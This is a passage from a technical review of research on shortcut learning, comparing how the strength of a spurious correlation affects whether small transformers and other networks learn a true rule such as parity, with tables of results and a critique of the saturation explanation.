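When there are two classes and r is below the chance ratio, a network can pass the test by predicting the opposite of the shortcut. Chou and Hoang avoided this problem by using two three-class tasks. The label is the remainder when the sum of the sequence is divided by 3. The shortcut is the remainder when the first number or the largest number, depending on the task, is divided by 3. In the sequence 6, 13, 2, 9, 11, the sum is 41, which leaves a remainder of 2. The first number leaves 0 and the largest leaves 1, so both shortcuts give the wrong label.

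At r = 0.15, well below the chance ratio of 1/3, the shortcut's answer is wrong in 85% of training sequences, so it mainly indicates which class to rule out. A network that only ruled out that class would have to guess between the other two and would get about half the counterexamples right, so a perfect score still requires the rest of the calculation.

With the first number as the shortcut, the successes out of 30 were:

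| Network | r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| One layer, two heads | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Two layers, one head | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Two layers, two heads | 28 | 0 | 27 |

The paper's strongest result is that no two-layer network succeeded at the chance ratio (r = 0.33), while most succeeded at ratios on either side of it. Having more counterexamples can't explain these successes, because there are more at r = 0.15 than at r = 0.33 but fewer at r = 0.50. Chou and Hoang conclude that success depends on how far r is from the chance ratio, regardless of direction.

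The correlation did not have to be strong either. At r = 0.50, answering with the first number's remainder would be right for only half the training sequences. Assuming that the two wrong remainders are equally common, the shortcut supplies about 0.09 bits of information about each label, compared with about 0.53 bits in the two-class task at r = 0.9. The success rate was nevertheless higher with the weaker correlation (27 runs against 23), although the tasks differ in other ways.

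Chou and Hoang write that one-layer networks show no dip at the chance ratio. This is true with one head, but with two heads the number of successful runs fell from 9 to 0 and then rose to 2. In two-layer networks, higher weight decay preserved the pattern but lowered its peaks. At this setting, two-layer networks with two heads succeeded in 17, 0 and 18 runs.

The results were much weaker when the largest number's remainder was the shortcut, and the effect of depth reversed:

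| Network | r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| One layer, two heads | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two layers, one head | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 8 | 1 | 5 |

At r = 0.50, the smallest network succeeded most often, with 15 successes compared with 0 and 5 for the two-layer designs. At the same ratio but with the higher weight decay, it had 11 successes, and no other design had more than one. Chou and Hoang report a peak success rate of 27% for this task, but that figure is for the two-layer, two-head network. The one-layer, one-head network reached 50%.

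They offer two reasons for the weak effect: a remainder is harder to calculate than a parity, and this shortcut is noisier than its two-class version. Both might explain why the deeper networks struggled, but they don't explain why the smallest one did so well. Its results contradict the idea that only larger networks can benefit. The increase for the two-layer, two-head network is uncertain. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, shows that a gap at least as large as 1 against 5 would appear about one time in five even if the network's true success rates at r = 0.33 and r = 0.50 were equal.

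### Shortcut first, rule later

Chou and Hoang plotted accuracy on the two test sets throughout training for all the networks trained at r = 0.9 in the main task. In the first phase, the networks learned the shortcut. One-layer networks classified nearly all the consistent examples correctly by the first check, and 59 of the 60 never got beyond this phase. Two-layer networks began the same way, and their accuracy on counterexamples fell towards zero.

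In the second phase, accuracy on the counterexamples rose towards 100%. The rise began after a few hundred epochs in some runs and after more than 10,000 in others, and it was sudden in some runs and gradual in others. Accuracy on the consistent examples stayed near perfect throughout, so these networks had not merely reversed the shortcut.

In the seven unsuccessful runs with two layers and two heads, the network may have kept the shortcut and memorised the exceptions, as large networks did with the celebrity faces. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (ICLR 2025) argue that such memorisation can bring the training loss down to zero, after which training no longer pushes the network to learn a rule that transfers. Chou and Hoang attribute the 23 successes to the counterexamples, which they found supplied most of the gradient once the network had mastered the shortcut.

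The second phase started so late in some runs that some of the seven might have succeeded with more than 15,000 epochs. Some of the balanced runs might have too, so the experiment does not show whether balanced networks would eventually have caught up.

The success counts also include runs that later lost the rule. At r = 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.4, 21 two-layer, two-head runs succeeded, but 15 of them lost the rule again, leaving six that kept it. Only one balanced run at the same weight decay ever succeeded, so at most one kept the rule. If r made no difference, a gap of six to one or larger would arise about one time in ten. At this weight decay, there is good evidence that imbalance helps a network reach the rule, but only weak evidence that it helps the network end training with it.

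Some networks in the main runs also seem to have regressed. A developer could save a copy of the network at each check and keep the best one, but identifying the best copy requires labelled counterexamples. Someone who did not know about the shortcut would not have these, and ordinary test data would largely hide the regression.

### What happened in the balanced runs

The 30 two-layer, two-head networks trained on balanced data (r = 0.5) had not fully learned the task, even for data like their own training data. Half of all sequences in the balanced training distribution are counterexamples, so a network that handled that distribution perfectly would also classify the 2,048 test counterexamples perfectly. None of the 30 networks did so at any check. The comparison between balanced and unbalanced data is therefore not one between competent networks that failed to transfer and competent networks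 that succeeded.

The experiment therefore compares networks that learned to calculate parity with networks that did not. The shortcut helped networks learn the task at all. The usual harm from shortcuts still appeared in the networks that kept using the shortcut at r = 0.9.

The success counts for the balanced runs do not distinguish a network that guessed on every new sequence from one that made a few mistakes. An ordinary held-out score would show how badly these runs failed. Chou and Hoang's two test sets each contain only one kind of example, so neither provides that score alone. At r = 0.5, the average accuracy on the two sets would provide it, but their plots of accuracy on both sets cover the runs at r = 0.9.

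Those counts also don't show whether the balanced networks had fitted their training data. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes how a network can do so without finding the rule. In its parity task, only three entries in a long list of plus and minus ones determine the label. A network can at first reach high training accuracy by using incidental patterns in the irrelevant entries, but those patterns fail on new lists. Sometimes the network learns the rule long after it has fitted the training data, which researchers call grokking. The balanced networks might have fitted their data and needed more training to learn the rule, or they might never have fitted the data.

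Chou and Hoang also measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change a little. The balanced two-layer, two-head networks ended training with an average sharpness of about 95, compared with 39 for the same design at r = 0.9. This is weak evidence that the balanced networks may have fitted the training data in a fragile way. Several other kinds of network also ended training with high sharpness, and Chou and Hoang do not treat it as a reliable sign of whether a network will generalise.

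### The size of the training set

There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five numbers from 0 to 19. A training set of 16,384 covers about 0.5% of them. In a variant of the main task, Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10, which reduces the possibilities to 161,051 and raises the coverage to about 10%. Each setting had 10 seeds instead of 30. At a weight decay of 0.1, the successes out of 10 were:

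| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| One layer, two heads | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Two layers, one head | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Two layers, two heads | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two-layer, two-head network had failed in every balanced run of the main task, but it succeeded in every balanced run of this one, so the shortcut could not improve its results. At the higher weight decay, the same network succeeded in 10, 8 and 8 runs, so imbalance did not help there either. For the two-layer, one-head network, the rise from 7 to 10 successful runs is too small to distinguish from chance with so few seeds, and at the higher weight decay its counts were 8, 6 and 8.

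The variant confirms that a strong shortcut can trap a one-layer network, but it doesn't reproduce the benefit for larger networks. Chou and Hoang nevertheless say that it confirms the interaction between imbalance and capacity. They say the benefit is missing because the variant is easier, which moves the capacity threshold below the two-layer, two-head design.

The variant could be easier for three reasons. The network has fewer numbers to learn about, and it sees twenty times as large a share of the possible sequences. Parity is also slightly easier to guess, because six of the numbers from 0 to 10 are even and five are odd, so someone who sees four numbers can predict the parity of the sum slightly better than chance. To test the effect of coverage alone, one could return to the numbers 0 to 19 and train balanced networks on about 325,000 sequences, which would again cover 10%. If they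 succeeded, imbalance would seem to help in the main task by making up for scarce data. If they still failed, imbalance would be providing a benefit that additional balanced data could not.

### How far the result is likely to carry

The choice of optimiser may matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam, on which AdamW is based, with plain SGD for training a three-layer network on a task where a complex true rule always matches the label and a simpler spurious one matches it only part of the time. Both rules are staircase functions, which build up from simple terms to longer ones. The network trained with Adam had higher accuracy on the test data, while the one trained with SGD relied heavily on the simple feature. When the researchers retrained the last layer to see what each network had learned, Adam's features tracked the true rule more closely than SGD's did, and the spurious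 rule less closely.

That work, which doesn't test whether raising r helps, suggests that a network trained with AdamW is more likely to move on from a shortcut than one trained with SGD. If so, some of Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks might have remained in the first phase under SGD, and the benefit of imbalance could shrink or disappear. Repeating the main comparison with SGD would test this.

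No other group seems to have repeated the experiment yet. The nearest independent work is theoretical. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a true rule equivalent to the parity of two inputs, alongside a simpler shortcut. They find that the shortcut suppresses learning of the true rule when the correlation is perfect. This is compatible with Chou and Hoang's result, because the optimiser, network and input differ, and a perfect correlation leaves no examples in which the shortcut fails.

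There are two versions of Chou and Hoang's paper. They give the same success counts but contradict each other on whether one-layer networks attend to the largest number, which affects the explanation of the result more than the result itself. Chou and Hoang warn against extending their findings directly beyond small synthetic transformers. They also note that the time taken to find the rule varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 3,700 epochs for the two-layer, two-head network at r = 0.9 and the higher weight decay.

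The experiment would take little computation to repeat. Chou and Hoang used processors on Kaggle, an online data science platform, and needed about seven hours for every 10 seeds. At that rate, repeating the comparison that gave 0 and 23 successes would take about 42 hours. Recording accuracy on the training set and both test sets in the balanced runs would add little to this, and would show whether those networks had memorised their data or never fitted it.

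## When a similar correlation helps a little, slows learning or blocks it

Chou and Hoang's networks always had some counterexamples to learn from. At r = 1 there would be none, so the shortcut and the true rule would fit the training data equally well. Adding another million pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand would not distinguish between the two.

A few counterexamples are enough to make a difference. The background rule for cows and camels has a loss of 0.469 bits per picture at r = 0.9 and still has a loss of 0.011 bits at r = 0.999. A network can remove that loss by learning the true rule or memorising the exceptions. At r = 1 there is no loss to remove, so a network can find the true rule only if its design or earlier training makes it favour that rule over the shortcut. Otherwise, any benefit from raising r must peak somewhere between the chance ratio and 1.

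### Which feature a network favours when both fit

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) studied networks at r = 1, where the shortcut always agrees with the true feature. They trained a ResNet-18 on stacked images similar to those of Shah and colleagues, with the true feature in the bottom half and the shortcut in the top half. To find out which half the network relied on, they blanked out the top half of the test images.

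They expected the network to rely on whichever half was easier for it, and they measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of the network, they guessed an image's label from the training images that produced the most similar activity there. The prediction depth is the first layer after which this guess no longer changes, so easy images have a low depth. The results, averaged over four runs, were:

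| Shortcut (average depth) | True feature (average depth) | Accuracy with the shortcut blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
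| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

When the shortcut was harder than the true feature, the networks classified almost every image correctly without it. Murali and colleagues call such shortcuts benign, which is different from helpful, because the networks had learned the true feature and made little use of the shortcut. When digits were the easier shortcut, accuracy fell to chance. A network can therefore learn the true feature at r = 1, but in these experiments it did so reliably only when that feature was easier than the shortcut.

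The last row is less clear. The shortcut was a white patch in the corner of one of the two Japanese characters, and accuracy without it varied by about 20 points either side of the average, so at least one of the four runs must have learned something about the digits. The patch and the digits were 1.1 layers apart in difficulty, compared with 1.7 and 2.8 for the halves in the other two rows with an easy shortcut. The order in which a network learned them may therefore have depended more on its random starting weights. The result does not show that the patch helped, because there is no comparison at r = 0.5 and 0s are easy to tell from 1s without any help.

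Difficulty depends on the network as well as the data. Murali and colleagues give the example of sorting digits into odd and even when odd digits have a white patch in the bottom right corner and even digits have one in the bottom left. The patch harms an ordinary fully connected network, which can use the patch's location. It is benign for a network that processes each part of the image separately and then pools the results without keeping track of location, because that network cannot use the patch to separate odd from even.

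They formally define a shortcut as harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training labels harder for the network to predict. By this definition, Chou and Hoang's shortcuts would probably count as harmful. The two-layer, two-head networks struggled to learn the labels at r = 0.5, but at r = 0.9 even a network that used only the shortcut got 90% of them right. Yet most of those networks went on to find the true rule. Whether a shortcut makes the training task easier is therefore a poor guide to its effect once there are counterexamples.

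### A modest correlation between position and shape

Some evidence from images suggests that a correlation weaker than r = 1 can help. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained networks to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. The images came from dSprites, a collection of about 700,000 synthetic images in which a shape's size, orientation and position vary independently.

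The shortcut was horizontal position. The researchers replaced a fraction b of the training images, called the bias level, with images that showed squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the remaining images, position had no relation to shape, so about a third of them followed the same pattern by luck. The spurious ratio is therefore

r = b + (1 − b)/3.

At b = 0.4, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. O'Mahony and colleagues tested the networks on images in which position said nothing about shape:

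| Bias level (b) | Spurious ratio (r) | Accuracy on the unbiased test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | Above baseline |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | Above baseline |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Highest |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | Below baseline |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | Close to chance |

The benefit rose and then fell, as expected if a correlation can help only while there are enough counterexamples. The result also avoids one problem with the parity experiment, where the balanced networks had not learned their task. Here, networks trained without bias already classified new images easily, and the correlation still improved performance.

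But the evidence is weak. The researchers used only five random seeds at each bias level, and they report the direction of the improvement but not its size. The finding was also incidental to their main subject, interpreting the activity of individual neurons. They suggest that the shortcut provides an extra signal that helps gradient descent find a better solution, but they did not test this.

Average accuracy on an unbiased test can also rise without any improvement on counterexamples. Three of the nine combinations of shape and position follow the shortcut. In unbiased training data, each combination makes up about 11% of the images. At b = 0.5, each of the three consistent combinations makes up 22%, and each of the other six makes up less than 6%. As an invented example, if accuracy without bias were 90% on every combination, and the bias raised it to 99% on the consistent combinations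 but lowered it to 87% on the others, the average would rise to 91%. Worst-group accuracy would fall from 90% to 87%, because the networks would have become worse at recognising shapes in unexpected places.

Activity in the last hidden layer suggests that the networks did learn more about shape. O'Mahony and colleagues compared the activity that 1,000 test images produced there. At b = 0.5, images of the same shape produced similar activity, and this pattern was clearer than in networks trained without bias. Images with the same position also produced somewhat similar activity, so these networks encoded the shortcut while their accuracy improved. At b = 0.7, the pattern for shape was weaker and the one for position was stronger. By b = 0.9, only position had a clear pattern. However, the researchers judged these patterns by eye, so a difference as small as the one between no bias and b =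 0.5 needs a numerical test.

### Slower learning when the shortcut has its own inputs

A shortcut can also delay the learning of parity. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used lists of +1s and −1s as data. In each list, the core entries determine the label, a separate set determines the shortcut's answer, and the rest are random. In the parity version, the label is the product of the core entries. If these are +1, −1 and −1, the label is +1. If the shortcut entries are −1 and +1, the shortcut's answer is −1, which differs from the label, so the list is a counterexample to the shortcut.

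Changing one core entry in such a list reverses the label but not the shortcut's prediction. In Chou and Hoang's sequences, changing the largest number from 17 to 18 reverses both.

Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, which add up the terms x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on and take the sign of the total. A network can learn a staircase one term at a time, because each term alone gives some information about the label. Parity gives no such partial information. Both kinds of function are harder to learn when they depend on more entries, so the researchers could adjust the difficulty of the shortcut and the true rule separately. Their λ, the fraction of consistent examples, is the same as r.

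They trained their networks, most of which had two layers and 100 hidden units, with SGD on a constant supply of new examples. To measure progress, they multiplied the network's answer (+1 or −1) by the correct one and averaged the product over balanced data. This average, which they call core correlation, is 1 for a network that is always right and 0 for one that guesses or follows only the shortcut. They counted how many epochs of 10,000 new examples the network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, or 97.5% accuracy. In the main comparisons, they repeated each setting 30 times.

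The networks learned the true rule more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or its correlation with the label, r, was stronger. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the true rule caused some delay. Training time changed little until r reached about 0.8, then rose steeply. On the parity tasks, the delay was especially long above 0.9. The networks eventually learned the true rule perfectly, even at r = 0.99.

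Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the threshold. At the start of training, the gradient towards the shortcut grows with r, and it exceeds the gradient towards the true rule only when the correlation is strong enough. Later, a stronger correlation makes it harder for gradient descent to undo what the network has learned about the shortcut. Their theory also predicts that the gradient towards the true rule weakens once the network has fully learned the shortcut.

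A correlation had less opportunity to help in these experiments than in Chou and Hoang's. With unlimited new data, the networks learned the rule whether or not the shortcut was informative, so their success rate could not rise. A correlation could have helped only by speeding up learning, but it slowed learning down.

Limited data removed that ceiling, but it is not enough by itself to make a shortcut useful. In one set of parity experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 lists of 20 entries, roughly 2% of the about 1.05 million possible lists, compared with 0.5% in Chou and Hoang's main task. Many runs ended with a low core correlation, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 examples, ratios above 0.9 significantly lowered the networks' final performance. Stronger correlations also lowered it on the staircase task when data was limited.

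The two phases that Chou and Hoang observed also appeared in these parity experiments. On the staircase tasks, however, networks learned parts of the shortcut and the true rule at the same time. Networks therefore commonly rely on the shortcut early in training when it is much simpler than the rule, but this stage is not necessary for learning.

In the parity and staircase networks, the hidden units that specialised in the shortcut early on remained specialised in it, and other units later learned the true rule. Qiu and colleagues infer that a small network might never learn the rule because the shortcut takes up part of its capacity. This supports Chou and Hoang's explanation for the failure of their one-layer networks, though neither paper tests it by counting the free units.

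When r was about 0.6, the shortcut units faded as the network learned the true rule, but at high ratios they persisted even when the loss function penalised large weights. Similar persistence might explain why 15 of Chou and Hoang's networks returned to the shortcut after finding the rule, since a network that still contains the shortcut would need only a small change in its weights to rely on it again.

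The pattern was similar for stacked images with a ratio of 0.95, where the true task was to distinguish trucks from cars. In networks that started from random weights, simpler shortcuts did more damage to final performance. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to both the difficulty of the shortcut and the strength of its correlation. Pretraining can thus give a network the preference for the true rule that it needs when counterexamples are rare.

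Qiu and colleagues note that real features may be less separate than the ones they studied, and that a correlated feature can sometimes provide useful information about the true feature. Their networks could not use the shortcut this way because the label was calculated without its entries.

### A proof for shortcuts with almost no exceptions

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a strong enough shortcut can stop a network from learning a simple form of parity in the time it would otherwise need. Their λ is the fraction of counterexamples (r = 1 − λ), so a spurious ratio of 0.9 is λ = 0.1 in their notation but λ = 0.9 in Qiu and colleagues'.

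Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two entries, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third entry is the shortcut, and the others are random. The first three entries can combine in eight ways. At r = 0.9, the four combinations in which the shortcut matches the label each make up 22.5% of the data, and the four in which it doesn't each make up 2.5%. As in the longer parity tasks, neither of the first two entries predicts the label on its own.

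The network has two layers and trains by SGD on new examples at every step. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how fast each hidden unit's weights grow in the shortcut and XOR directions. They divide training into two main phases.

In the first phase, all the weights are small. The correlation between the third entry and the label pushes directly on the shortcut weights. The push on the XOR weights is about √d times smaller, or 10 times smaller for a list of 100 entries. Both kinds of weight then grow geometrically, but the shortcut weights start so far ahead that by the end of the phase the network outputs the third entry on nearly every input.

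The second phase takes up most of the training. The shortcut weights grow at a rate proportional to

r − q,

where q is roughly the probability that the network assigns to the shortcut's answer. Growth slows as q approaches r. At the same time, the growing shortcut suppresses the growth of the XOR weights, and this effect becomes exponentially stronger as the network becomes more confident.

The main result, Theorem 3.2, shows that the network relies on the shortcut after training that would have been long enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. By that point, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on consistent examples and 0% on counterexamples.

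The theorem applies when the fraction of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer, so r need not be exactly 1. A fraction of 1/√d would meet this condition, but a fixed fraction would not, whether it was 10% or 0.1%. The theorem therefore does not cover Chou and Hoang's experiments at r = 0.9. It also does not rule out that the network would learn XOR with longer training.

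The condition matters because the growth rate of the shortcut weights depends on r. If r is fixed at 0.9, the weights stop growing when the network assigns a probability of about 0.9 to the shortcut's answer. If they overshoot, they shrink again, which weakens the suppression and may let XOR grow. If r instead moves towards 1 quickly enough as d grows, the shortcut weights keep growing throughout the period the theorem covers.

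LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations support this account, but they are only illustrations and have no error bars. They used lists of 100 entries and a network with 10 hidden units. In a run at r = 0.9, the XOR weights stayed small throughout the second phase. When counterexamples were common enough, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example perfectly, although other units continued to encode the shortcut. More units learned XOR as r moved closer to 0.5, so there is no sign in these simulations that a stronger correlation helps.

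They also analyse a simplified case with one hidden unit and a fixed r between 0.5 and 1. Once the shortcut weight has settled, the XOR weight grows geometrically at the rate

2r(1 − r) ln(r/(1 − r)),

and it eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. The rate at different ratios is:

| r | Growth rate of the XOR weight |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

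The formula peaks at about r = 0.82, so in this simplified case the true rule grows faster with a fairly strong shortcut than with a weak one. The factor r(1 − r) shrinks as counterexamples become rarer, but the logarithm grows because a stronger shortcut gives the hidden unit a larger output weight, which also speeds up the growth of the unit's other weights.

This benefit of the shortcut may be a product of the simplification. The calculation assumes that the unit's output weight is as large as its shortcut weight. At r = 0.5 the shortcut weight would be zero, so the formula predicts no growth in the XOR weight, yet LaBonte and Muthukumar's full network learned XOR when there was no shortcut. The formula is therefore unreliable near r = 0.5, the baseline for deciding whether a correlation helps. Near r = 1 the predicted growth falls towards zero, which agrees with the theorem and with the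 delays that Qiu and colleagues measured.

### Differences that could explain the results

Neither the strength of the correlation nor the number of layers can explain the different outcomes. Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks benefited at r = 0.9, but Qiu and colleagues' two-layer networks learned more slowly at the same ratio. Reusing a limited training set is not enough to explain the outcomes either, since Qiu and colleagues also did this and still found harm.

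One remaining difference is that the parity shortcuts were numbers that the true rule also needed. The gain that O'Mahony and colleagues found, if it is real, suggests that a shortcut can help even when the true rule doesn't need it. A network must extract position and shape from the same pixels, but a square's shape doesn't depend on where it appears.

The choice of optimiser may also explain the different results. Chou and Hoang used AdamW and O'Mahony and colleagues used Adam, whereas the experiments on lists of plus and minus ones used SGD. This fits the evidence from *The Rich and the Simple* that models trained with Adam rely less on a simple spurious feature. However, Qiu and colleagues used Adam for their stacked images, and simple shortcuts still did damage at a ratio of 0.95. None of these experiments changes only the optimiser, or only the overlap between shortcut and rule.

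| Study | Spurious ratio (r) | Training data | Layers | Does the rule use the shortcut's inputs? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and Hoang | 0.5 to 0.9 with two classes; 0.15 to 0.5 with three | 16,384 sequences, reused | 1 or 2 | Yes | Correlation often helps two-layer networks; at r = 0.9 it traps nearly all one-layer ones |
| O'Mahony and colleagues | 0.33 to 0.93 | Images sampled from about 700,000 | 6 | Same pixels, but position does not affect the label | Improvement up to 0.67, harm from 0.80 |
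| Qiu and colleagues, lists | 0.5 to 0.99 | Unlimited, or 20,000 to 60,000 examples reused | 2, with similar results for more | No | Slower learning; worse final performance when data is limited |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Approaching 1 in the theorem; fixed in the simulations | Unlimited | 2 | No | Shortcut blocks the rule in the theorem; rule eventually learned in simulations with enough counterexamples |
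| Murali and colleagues, stacked images | 1 | Images | 18 | No | Network learns the rule if it is easier than the shortcut, and usually fails if it is harder |

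## First explanation: counterexamples come to dominate the training signal

Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit of imbalance to what they call shortcut saturation. An example is saturated once the network classifies it so confidently that its loss is near zero and it barely affects training. Examples that the network gets wrong still affect the weights strongly.

The hypothesis is that, in the cows and camels example at r = 0.9, the network soon learns that grass means cow and sand means camel. The 900 pictures that fit this rule saturate, but the 100 counterexamples still have large losses, so they come to dominate the gradient. If the network has spare capacity, it reorganises around the true rule, which gets both kinds of picture right; otherwise it keeps using the background rule. At r = 0.5 the background never becomes a useful predictor, so neither group saturates and their gradients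 stay about the same size.

### Measurements of the two gradients

A group's gradient lists the effect of each weight on that group's average loss. One can picture it as an arrow whose length shows how strongly the group affects the weights. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In the task with the largest number as the shortcut, Chou and Hoang calculated one gradient on their test set of consistent examples and another on their test set of counterexamples. They divided the length of the counterexample gradient by the length of the consistent one. At the end of training, the averages over 30 runs were:

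| Network | r | Gradient ratio | Cosine similarity | Successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.46 | 10 |
| One layer, one head | 0.7 | 2.37 | −0.95 | 2 |
| One layer, one head | 0.9 | 8.84 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.7 | 2.57 | −0.50 | 13 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 16.8 | −0.08 | 23 |

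All six settings went through a period when the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. In the one-layer networks at the higher ratios, this conflict lasted until the end. The averages for the two-layer networks hide a split between runs that found the rule and runs that did not, so Chou and Hoang also compared final cosine similarities by outcome:

| Network | r | Successful runs | Unsuccessful runs |
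|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.62 |
| One layer, one head | 0.7 | −0.59 | −0.98 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.81 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.65 |

The balanced two-layer, two-head networks do not fit this pattern. The conflict ended in 28 of the 30 runs, but none found the rule. Chou and Hoang conclude that the end of the conflict is not enough by itself, and that these networks failed because the counterexamples' gradient never exceeded that of the consistent examples.

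Chou and Hoang also looked for the reorganisation inside the networks. They switched off individual attention heads to find those that improved accuracy on both test sets, and copied each head's activity between consistent examples and counterexamples to check that the head worked for both. In the two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, the first such head appeared after 960 epochs on average, compared with 3,226 in networks with one head per layer. They suggest that one head handles the shortcut, which concentrates the counterexamples' gradient on the other. However, such a head appeared in all 30 two-head networks at r = 0.9, including the seven that failed, and in 23 of the 30 balanced networks, none of which succeeded.

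Chou and Hoang say that their evidence is correlational and that "direct causal interventions remain future work". The timing of the measurements is a particular problem, because many of the successful networks had already learned the rule by the end of training. A network that classifies both groups correctly has little left to learn from either, so the conflict may have ended because the network learned the rule. The gradient ratio is also hard to interpret in such a network, because it divides one very small number by another. Chou and Hoang suggest that the reorganisation reduces the consistent examples' gradient further. To support a causal account, the ratio would have to rise before accuracy on the counterexamples does.

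### The pull towards the true rule

The gradient ratio compares two test sets of equal size, but at r = 0.9 consistent examples are nine times as common as counterexamples in training. Suppose a network has learned only the background rule for cows and camels. Qiu and colleagues prove that such a network minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of r, here 0.9. Its predictions are then calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

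With two classes, the strength of an example's effect on the network's output is proportional to its residual, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The residual is 0.1 for a consistent picture and 0.9 for a counterexample. One counterexample therefore has nine times the effect of one consistent picture, but the totals are equal:

900 × 0.1 = 90 and 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The consistent pictures increase the network's reliance on the background, and the counterexamples reduce it. These effects cancel, so the network's confidence in the shortcut stays at 0.9. Both groups push the network towards the true rule, because that rule gives the right label for every picture. Their effects in that direction add up to 180, or 0.18 per picture.

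For comparison, a network that has learned nothing from 1,000 balanced pictures gives each label a probability of 0.5, so every residual is 0.5 and the pull towards the true rule is 0.5 per picture. The pull at r = 0.9 is 36% as strong as this.

Qiu and colleagues derived the general form of this result for a network in which one part has learned the shortcut and the rest has learned nothing. The pull is 2r(1 − r), compared with 1/2 when the shortcut is uninformative, so the shortcut multiplies it by 4r(1 − r). The same calculation at other ratios gives:

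| r | Effect of one counterexample relative to one consistent example | Pull towards the true rule | Pull relative to balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.18 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.02 | 4% |

As r rises, each counterexample has more influence relative to a consistent example, but the total pull towards the true rule becomes weaker. The saturation hypothesis relies on the first effect and leaves out the second. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of one hidden unit has the same structure. In it, the two groups' effects subtract along the shortcut and add along the true rule, which produces the factor 2r(1 − r) in the growth rate.

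The loss of pull shrinks as the network learns the rule. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for this later stage, which assumes that the network keeps adjusting its reliance on the shortcut to the best level. Under this formula, the pull at r = 0.9 starts at 36% of its value on balanced data and rises to about 56% once the part of the network that has learned the true rule would be 90% confident on its own. It approaches 60% as that confidence approaches certainty, so it never reaches the balanced value.

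The algebra behind 4r(1 − r) also has a consequence for Chou and Hoang's networks that neither paper states. The factor applies to anything an unused part of the network could start to learn, not only the true rule. Once the network has a calibrated version of the shortcut, the unused part receives a gradient in the same direction as it would at the start of training on balanced data, but at 36% of the size. The counterexamples therefore do not give the unused part better guidance. Any benefit would have to come from the parts that have already learned the shortcut, from memorised examples or from the way the optimiser uses the gradient.

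The optimiser could limit the harm. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so reducing every gradient to 36% of its size would slow SGD but barely change the size of AdamW's steps. This might explain why the smaller gradients did not prevent Chou and Hoang's networks from learning the rule, but not why they learned it more often than the balanced networks.

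### Saturation as a cause of failure

Other researchers have used saturation to explain why shortcuts do harm. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a two-layer network with 500 hidden units that separates points on a plane into two classes. In one arrangement of the points, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it used only the horizontal one. According to the paper, once the network could classify the points by one coordinate, their gradients became too small for it to learn to use the other.

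Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured a similar pattern in real text. They trained networks to detect toxic online comments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In an ordinary classifier, the gradients of the majority examples quickly vanished. Those of the minority examples started high, as expected under Chou and Hoang's hypothesis, but eventually decayed too. The classifier averaged 90.6% accuracy but scored 53.3% on its worst group. Li and colleagues attribute these results to the network memorising the minority examples after fitting the majority with the shortcut.

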